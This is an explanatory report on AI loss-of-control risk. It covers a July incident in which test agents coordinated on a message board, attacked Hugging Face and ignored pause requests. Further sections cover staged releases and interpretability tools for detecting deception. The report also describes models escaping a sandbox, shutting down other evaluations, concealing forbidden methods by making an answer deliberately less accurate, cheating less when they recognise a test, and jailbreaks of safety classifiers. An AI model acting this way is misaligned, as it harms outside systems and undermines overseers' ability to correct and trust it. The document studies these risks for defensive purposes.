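OpenAI and Anthropic were able to stop these agents once they knew about them. Several conditions could remove that ability, and most were present to some degree in July.

One way an unnoticed fault can become a loss of control is through the number of copies, since every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same faults. If 500 contractors faced an impossible test, some might cheat, but others would probably report them. By contrast, of the 533 agents that used the message board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Because copies share faults, a company also gains less than it might expect by having one copy check another's work.

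A fault can also outlast the model it began in. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it. If a model with this habit wrote practice tasks for its successor or scored the successor's answers, it could pass the habit on, and deleting the first model would not remove the habit from the successor. OpenAI was concerned enough to stop work on models derived from the research model as well, although the July attack is not an example of a fault passed on in this way.

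Wide access makes an intrusion harder to clean up. To remove an intruder, staff need a complete list of the passwords it copied, the accounts it made and the programs it left behind. On 19 July, before OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of a shared system. The later agents could benefit from the earlier agents' work without running at the same time.

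Nobody outside OpenAI depended on the agents in these tests, so the company could end the tests without harming customers. It would be much harder to switch off a model that runs a hospital's records or maintains a bank's software. Managers might keep a faulty system running because stopping it would do more immediate damage. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines its supervisors, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it properly. Dependence can lead to passive loss of control even if the model has no bad intent.

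A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public, and withdrawing even a private model takes time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it then found another copy running and stopped it on 29 July. The company expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

Defenders can still repair computers and change passwords after a model's weights are published, so not every later harm is permanent. But they would have to keep doing so for as long as people ran the model.

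### Amodei's forecast

Amodei fears that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet.

His forecast assumes a large rise in capability, which is plausible. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would manage tasks about three times as long after six months and ten times as long after 12. Nobody knows whether this would be enough to hijack the entire internet, which would require defeating many different defenders, some of whom will also be using better AI.

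The swarm would also have to keep running. July's agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their test runs ended. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had finished, and activity against Hugging Face fell. A later swarm could continue by copying its weights to other computers, which is difficult, or by leaving behind ordinary malicious software, which runs without an AI model. The botnet in Amodei's scenario would be ordinary software, so the scenario does not require a model to escape.

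The assumption that misalignment stays the same is easier to question. In Anthropic's re-creation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These improvements are large, but a lower rate per agent may not protect against a swarm, because one agent's message can recruit hundreds of others. Anthropic also warns that the results may not carry over to real systems, because before doing harm, its newer models always said, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

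Amodei calls the July agents a "fanatically devoted collective", which exaggerates how united they were. Some refused to take part, others got in each other's way, and at least one group ignored requests to pause. A more capable swarm might coordinate better, or its more powerful members might still get in each other's way.

The damage was small, as people who doubt the forecast point out, but that was partly because the agents were looking for information about a test. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have done much more harm.

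The incident was contained, though OpenAI deserves only part of the credit. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, and the agents' activity there had already declined because their runs were ending. One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning "might be the last one we get".

Another objection is that "going rogue" is the wrong description. A critic quoted in Fortune says that in Anthropic's case the agents did exactly what people told them to do. This is partly true, since Anthropic had asked Claude to hack and had not said which systems were off limits. But the objection does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had told its agents to use only one flaw and they spent days on other methods.

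The mechanism Amodei describes is therefore well supported, but his timing is not. The events of July showed that a fault shared by many copies of an AI can turn a test into an attack on outsiders. They did not show how much more capable a swarm would have to be to control the internet, and his essay gives no calculation to support his estimate of six to 12 months.

### What speed did and did not contribute

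The agents' speed clearly mattered to Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to make the company's servers reveal private data, and by that afternoon another was running its own code on them. A security team that reviewed its alerts once a day would have responded too late.

It explains much less about OpenAI's failure. The company had almost eight weeks between the first sighting of the message board and the link with Hugging Face, plenty of time even for slow human judgement. Poor communication between teams and a bad decision about one alert mattered more.

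The evidence that OpenAI was developing models too quickly is even weaker. OpenAI does not report that anyone skipped a check to meet a deadline. It already had suitable monitors and could have run them on the tests without slowing its research by months. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A company developing models at half the speed could have made the same mistake.

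Still, the pace of development probably made both companies' mistakes more serious. OpenAI was training several new research models in May and June, so a behaviour could become established before anyone studied it. It resumed testing on 7 July after two days of repairs, before it understood why the agents had been communicating. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of a model that newer ones had replaced by the time staff found the incident, which is partly why Anthropic has studied it in less depth than the others. As companies replace models faster, they will more often discover a fault only after the model that had it is no longer their newest.

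The new safeguards will make the next incident easier to interpret. If a company's agents again attack outsiders after it has left its monitors off or ignored an alert, the case for blaming poor supervision will be stronger. If they attack while the monitors are running and staff respond within 30 minutes, it will be much harder to argue that better management is enough.

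## Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users reached every ChatGPT user within about a day. In a staged release, a developer gives more people access to a model or loosens its limits in steps, and checks the results between steps. A fault that appears early affects fewer people, and the developer has a chance to repair it before going further.

### How a stage works

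Suppose a company has a new coding agent. The company might first release it to twenty trusted customers, who may run it on copies of their software but not on live systems. The company records every session, and a monitoring program searches the records for unauthorised actions. Before this stage begins, the company writes down the conditions for moving to the next one, such as 50,000 sessions without a serious unauthorised action. If a serious fault turns up, the company switches the agent off on its own servers and customers go back to the older model.

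Writing the condition down in advance matters because, by the end of a stage, the company has customers waiting and rivals catching up, and it will be tempted to accept whatever result it got.

Developers can divide a release in several ways:

- By model size: they publish a small version first and larger ones later.
- By user: they start with people they trust. The think tank IAPS calls this "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.
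- By permitted use: they allow some tasks, such as repairing software, and block others, such as attacking it.
- By autonomy: the agent at first proposes actions for a person to approve, later works alone for an hour, and eventually for days.

Autonomy is the most relevant of these to loss of control, because a model that needs approval for every action can do little damage before someone notices. The best-known staged releases have mostly relied on the other three.

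Limiting access to a new model is a safety measure only if somebody checks something before widening it. Developers also limit access because they are short of chips. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to subscribers in stages because it expected more demand than it could serve. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in an independent ranking in October 2026 while only selected users could try it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). This example shows how far ahead of public access the best models can be, but it doesn't show whether limiting access made anyone safer.

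### GPT-2 in 2019

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions later that year, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

Between these steps, OpenAI and outside partners studied what the published versions could do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated articles on a 10-point scale. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model only slightly higher, at 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it at scale. Two students at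 Brown University had also published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so OpenAI had less reason to hold back its own.

Staging by size worked for GPT-2 because each version gave a fair idea of how the next would behave. This is less likely when an ability appears suddenly. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview, the next step up, succeeded reliably in a later version of the test, so a trial of Opus 4.6 would have given little warning of this ability.

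Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later described six levels of openness in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available to other companies' programs through a connection called an API, downloadable, and fully open. More openness lets more outsiders study a model but gives the developer less control over it. The developer loses the most control when the model becomes downloadable, because it can no longer cut off access by closing a website. Every stage of the GPT-2 release was downloadable, so OpenAI could have halted the release but could not have taken back the copies people already had.

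### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Seven years later, Anthropic became the first developer since OpenAI with GPT-2 to withhold a new model from the public entirely at first, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos*. He adds that OpenAI had acted on general caution, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and write working attacks on them. The release took several steps in 2026:

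| Date | Who could use the model | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff (an early version) | A 24-hour review came first |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Defensive security work only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Each had to meet security requirements |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) | A weaker model answers requests on some topics |
| 12 June | No customers | US government order |
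| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) | A stricter filter on hacking requests |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the April stage, in which partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own important software before attackers could find them. Access was limited to approved organisations. Amazon's cloud business, for example, offered the model only to those on a list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). However, a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported.

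Anthropic made a wider release conditional on having safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these first on a less capable Opus model. That order was sensible, but Anthropic didn't publish how well the safeguards had to perform. On 2 June it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed strong enough safeguards. One week later, it launched Fable 5 and described its safeguards as robust enough for general release. Perhaps the last test results came in that week, or the earlier post was already out of date when it was published. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic met its condition or relaxed it.

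Anthropic also gave Glasswing partners the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many tasks, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all customer traffic for these models for 30 days to study attacks spread over many requests.

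Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much at first. A representative told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and it expected to block fewer harmless requests as testing continued. Starting strict and loosening later is a way of staging a release by permitted use. Its advantage over a list of approved users is that most people get most of the model straight away.

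### Taking access back

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff. It acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

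Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, logged it failing at 9:59 that evening. So a developer that knows it needs to withdraw a hosted model can do so worldwide in under five hours.

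It is unclear whether this withdrawal was justified. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but the government did lift the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

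The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A similar scale for a model's own misbehaviour would be at least as useful, since the people deciding whether to switch off a misbehaving agent also have little time to debate what counts as serious.

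### Was the caution about Mythos warranted?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful outside assessment of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

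Those benchmarks mostly measure how well models exploit flaws, and the evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much money had been spent on running them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better than earlier AI tools.

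In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic releases too few details for others to check its results. Willison was more sympathetic, writing in the title of his April post that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

Epoch's distinction mostly supports Anthropic. Defenders can do a lot by finding a flaw, but attackers also have to exploit it. Restricting a model that is unusually good at exploiting flaws therefore hinders attackers more than defenders, who could keep searching for flaws with public models.

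The restriction gave defenders less time for repairs than the headline numbers suggest. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. In a separate search of open-source projects, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The count was early and probably missed some repairs. But software companies conventionally allow 90 days for a repair before a flaw becomes public, and Fable 5 came out 63 days after Project Glasswing began. By then, Anthropic was relying on its classifiers rather than on defenders having finished their repairs.

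### What a small first stage can reveal

A first stage is good at exposing common or obvious faults, but like prerelease tests, it often misses rare ones because it includes too few sessions. A fault that appears once in 100,000 sessions will probably not appear in a first stage of 10,000. It is almost certain to appear in a million sessions, probably about ten times.

In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it. In one case, a model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method, and reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate.

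Even a million sessions may not be enough if the monitoring is weak. If a monitor detects only one such case in ten, the chance of catching at least one in a million sessions falls to about 63%. The sessions also need to be varied, because a million sessions of security work could miss a fault that appears only when an agent handles invoices.

Before Anthropic let staff use an early version of Mythos Preview as an agent, it limited access to a small group for 24 hours while researchers ran about a dozen kinds of test. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour emerged only afterwards, when staff used the model widely under monitoring and Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a tester asked the model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public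 websites, which nobody had asked it to do. In another, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down everyone's evaluations.

A small group of outside partners was also trying early versions, and they reported no serious incidents of this kind. This is only limited reassurance, because the partners probably ran far fewer sessions than Anthropic did, and Anthropic's automatic monitoring may have caught things that a customer would not notice or report.

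Anthropic gives several reasons why its 24-hour check missed so much. Its automated tester could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, and having only a day encourages people to look for blatant failures. Restricting the model to a few people also involves a tradeoff, because it limits both the damage the model can do and the variety of situations it encounters. A developer can reduce this tradeoff by adding varied users while keeping the agent's permissions low. An agent that can read a company's files but not change them will encounter most of the same situations and can do much less harm.

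### Staging and loss of control

Most of the safeguards in Fable 5 target people who misuse the model. A classifier that blocks requests for help with hacking does little to stop an agent from taking down the wrong server while doing what its user wanted. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but probably also carried the greatest alignment risk, because it was more capable and people trusted it with more. To limit the risk from autonomous use, Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse, but it left it to them to follow that advice.

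Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, think policymakers have paid too much attention to misuse. Since the 24-hour check missed the most worrying behaviour, they argue that testing before release cannot be the main means of control. They would put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling, and repeated decisions about whether a model may keep running. In most releases so far, the developer decides once and then needs a reason to reverse that decision. Requiring it to justify keeping the model running at each review would be an improvement.

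Their proposal would still miss a company's internal use of a model if the stages began with customers. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner was announced. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic intended for internal use only. A public release schedule has no effect on a model like that. The 24-hour check shows that a company can stage internal use too, though a single day was evidently too short.

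A model that behaves well only while it thinks someone is watching is a harder problem. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behaviour tests. Staging has an advantage here, because a model should be less likely to suspect a test when it is doing real customers' work. But if developers watch the early stages more closely than the later ones, a model that could tell the difference would behave well early on and misbehave later. More sessions in the early stages would not expose the fault, because it would be absent from them, however common it was later.

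There is no evidence that Mythos Preview did this. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term deception, and the attempts it detected to get round restrictions were never subtle. This is mildly reassuring at best, because subtle attempts are the ones monitoring would miss. A developer can guard against the problem by monitoring a random share of sessions as closely after wide release as before it, so that misbehaving never looks safer to the model at a later stage.

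### When others catch up

Holding back a dangerous ability works only while nobody else offers it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Epoch similarly estimates that if the earlier trend continued, AI progress would match the April version of Mythos Preview by about November 2026, with a plausible range from July 2026 to May 2027.

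The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but they can already do some of the work that Fable 5's safeguards block. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws that the Amazon researchers reported Fable 5 finding, and could also show how to exploit one of them. This was routine defensive work, so it does not show how far Kimi lags on the harder attacks that set Mythos apart. Still, the estimates from Anthropic and Epoch suggest that a developer planning to hold back a hacking ability for a year should expect to lose much of the benefit before the year ends.

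Releasing a model in stages still gives some protection against faults in the model's own behaviour, and so against loss of control, after rivals have caught up. If Anthropic's model tends to exceed its permissions, keeping it away from power grids prevents that particular model from damaging them, even if a rival has published an equally capable one. Anthropic's restrictions no longer protect anyone from attackers, however, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. Staging also becomes harder to justify commercially, because each further month of caution costs a company more when its rivals sell the same ability without limits.

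### The case for opening early

People who favour early, wide release can also argue from the session arithmetic that only large numbers of varied users will expose the rarest faults, and that it is better to find them in today's models than in more capable ones. Wide access also helps defenders who would never be included in a list of 50 organisations. Caution can also hinder legitimate work. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including those from researchers working on treatments.

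The case is weaker for agents with broad permissions, because a single session might do permanent damage even after many harmless ones. But Fable 5 reached the public with most of its abilities intact nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, which suggests that developers don't always have to choose.

Restricted access also concentrates power, because the developer can decide which banks, hospitals and competitors get better protection. Project Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's richest companies, and Anthropic took another eight weeks to extend the programme to many water, power and healthcare organisations. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* announces a similar programme that gives advanced models to a "trusted group" of customers and agencies. Google also reserved a specialised security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments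 and trusted partners without publishing how it selects them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

Limits that users can't see make this worse. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 listed three kinds of safeguard, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the system card described a fourth. After complaints, Anthropic apologised for safeguards that had altered some answers without telling the user, and replaced them with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026). Researchers had objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations of the model. Attackers may find the visible version easier to probe, but outside testing is one of the few checks on a developer's claims, and it doesn't work if the developer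 secretly gives testers a worse model.

Access now depends less on Anthropic's invitations. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work. Open applications and published criteria address much of the complaint about favouritism among customers, but the developer still has the model first, without most of the limits it sets for everyone else.

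## Examining a model's internals before it is used

A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching could pass its prerelease tests and then the closely monitored early stages of its release. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares looking for deceit through behaviour alone to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be of some use but is obviously unreliable.

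Behavioural tests may understate how often a model cheats if the model recognises that it is being tested. In a small experiment from November 2026, peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, evaluators whose test the model recognised would have measured only about a fifth of the true rate.

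Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers a second source of evidence. Disguising the calculations behind an answer should be harder for a model than writing a reassuring one.

### What there is to look at

A model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

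Units called neurons do much of the computation in each layer. Each neuron computes one number from the list, multiplies its own fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result back to the list.

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record its activations, but customers who use it over the internet usually can't, and neither can most outside testers. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2, for example, relied mainly on remote access.

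People can't interpret the raw numbers inside a model just by reading them. Researchers have several methods for extracting information from these numbers, and each can fail in a different way.

### Probes

A probe is a very simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one that detects lying, researchers collect texts in which the model lies and texts in which it tells the truth, and record the activations for each. They then fit this formula:

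*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

- *x* is the list of activations.
- *w* is a list of the same length, which holds the importance of each activation. *w*·*x* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
- *b* is a constant that shifts the result up or down.
- *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- *p* is the estimated probability that the model is lying.

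The developer fits the probe by finding the *w* and *b* that give high values of *p* for the lies and low values for the true statements. The probability *p* is 50% when *w*·*x* + *b* is 0 and about 95% when it is 3. The developer then picks a level of *p* above which the probe raises an alarm.

Probes use so little compute that developers can run them on every word a model produces. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes", which he calls simple and boring but effective.

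A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be what the researchers intended. If most of the lies came from role-play, the probe might detect fiction rather than lying. The right examples are also hard to collect, because the lies that matter most are ones a model tells for its own reasons, and researchers mostly have lies they asked a model to tell.

When a fault is rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate probe can be false. Suppose a probe catches 99% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one case in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million cases, 100 are bad, and the probe flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good cases, which is 9,999. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

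A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If another check with the same accuracy examined only the cases the first one flagged, it would flag about 98 bad cases and 100 good ones, so about half of its alarms would be correct. But two probes fitted to the same examples would probably share many mistakes, so a person or a different AI model reading the transcript would be a better second check.

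### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its builders thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list the concepts a model uses without anyone naming them in advance.

Amodei describes a problem from Anthropic's early work on language models. Researchers found some neurons with a clear meaning, but most seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

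A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It turns each list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of "features", *f*, most of which are zero. From the features alone, it then tries to rebuild the original list. If *x̂* is the rebuilt version, training minimises:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *c* × (|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + |*f*₃| + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is large if the features leave out information. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is large if many features are active at once. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. The penalty makes the autoencoder describe each activation with a few features instead of thousands, and these features often correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers, or an AI model they use, label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

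Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, including one for hedging or hesitating. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million would be about 3% of the total at most. The autoencoder also reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly, and could miss a concept that matters for safety. A feature labeled "deception" because it responded to deception in the texts someone checked may respond to something else in other texts. And researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each new model, which takes computing power and time.

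### Steering

Probes and autoencoders show that a model's activations contain some information. They don't show that the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see what happens to its behaviour:

*x*′ = *x* + *a* × *v*

Here *v* is a direction, a list of numbers that represents some concept, and *a* sets how strongly to add it. Making *a* negative suppresses the concept. Researchers can get *v* from an autoencoder feature, or they can take the average activations on texts that involve the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

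For a safety check, the useful direction in a model's activations is the one that represents being tested. An evaluator can suppress it, rerun the test and compare the results. If the model starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

The result can be ambiguous. If *a* is too large, the model's output becomes incoherent. The direction may also represent more than its label suggests. For example, suppressing "this is a test" might also suppress "something here is suspicious", which would make a well-meaning model more careless. Evaluators can partly check for this by testing whether random directions of the same size do as much harm.

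### Putting internal states into words

A newer kind of tool describes a model's activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original.

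This training does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, but they still read as plausible interpretations. In tests on three Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

An evaluator can read these descriptions without knowing beforehand what to look for, which is an advantage over a probe. But the verbaliser is a language model, and it could add a plausible detail that is not in the activation, especially if leaving it out would not improve the reconstruction. Such a detail is easy to believe because the text is fluent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, a step that an evaluator in a hurry would be tempted to skip.

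### Hiding a fault and looking for it

Researchers can test these tools by planting a fault in a model and asking people who haven't been told what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, describes the best-known experiment. The researchers gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training, even when the scores are mistaken.

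Researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 scoring mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these mistakes. The model also exploited the rest, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of exploiting scoring mistakes and not just a set of habits.

Four teams then looked for the fault. Three had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim within three days. The fourth had neither and could only talk to the model, and it failed. Amodei notes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. They also searched the training data, so the experiment can't show how much of the success came from looking inside the model, though it is good evidence that access matters.

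Having four teams of specialists examine every new model would be too slow and expensive, so Anthropic has tried using AI agents instead. In July 2025, its researchers reported that an agent found the same planted aim in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the results of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

Newer tools have helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents with other tools on a benchmark that involves investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. They sometimes succeeded without seeing the training data, which matters because when a fault wasn't planted, nobody knows which of the training data to search.

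Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried a simpler approach as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. They compared each neuron in a model before and after extra training that planted a hidden behaviour, which helped an auditor find the behaviour. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers alone could easily have missed.

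Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, because researchers know they exist and they are usually self-contained. A commenter on Nanda's essay about deceptive AI points out that companies put far more effort into giving their commercial models a friendly, reassuring manner than researchers put into disguising an experimental one. Asking a model about its aims may therefore work better in these experiments than on a real product, which would be a reason to rely more on internal evidence.

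### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic has published internal checks in the system cards for its models since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness:

| Model | Date | A finding from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Suppressing signs of test awareness made some misbehaviour more common |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The model sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so |
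| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | It privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | It represented some reckless actions as transgressive while taking them |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Test awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts |

The 29% and 43% figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise. An AI judge scored each Mythos 5.2 transcript from 1 to 10, and only scores of 6 or more count towards the 43%. As cheema explains, scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, and also cases where the model recognised the test but this was not connected to anything it did. The share of transcripts in which the model noticed the test at all could therefore be considerably higher than 43%.

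The suppression experiments are the most useful of these checks because they measure the effect on behaviour. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos compare the alignment section of a 2026 system card with the company's internal discussions. Mythos called the section a fair summary. It listed the finding that suppressing test awareness increased deception more than it had in recent earlier models among the concerns that had received most attention inside Anthropic. Developers should take such a trend seriously, even if deception is still rare.

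Examining a model's internals can change how people understand its faults. If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 registers its reckless actions as transgressive, telling the model that they are forbidden would do little good. *Overview*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that internal states resembling positive emotions made that model act more impulsively, while negative ones made it more cautious, which few people would have guessed from reading transcripts.

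### How the findings affect a release

Anthropic released every model in the table, though it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. There is no clear public example of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of something it found in a model's activations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment is low, partly on the grounds that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It supports this claim with four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how the company trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Internal checks can contribute to that assessment, but the claim also rests on the other three arguments. The report adds that other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the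 claim were wrong.

Combining evidence in this way is sensible, but it means that no single internal result decides the matter. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If so, several of the arguments would weaken together, because experience with earlier models also consists largely of watching how they behaved.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are "a function of vibes". The company collects a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement, without having said which number would have changed it. He thinks most of the decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2's misalignment is low. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk because of what its models did in cybersecurity tests.

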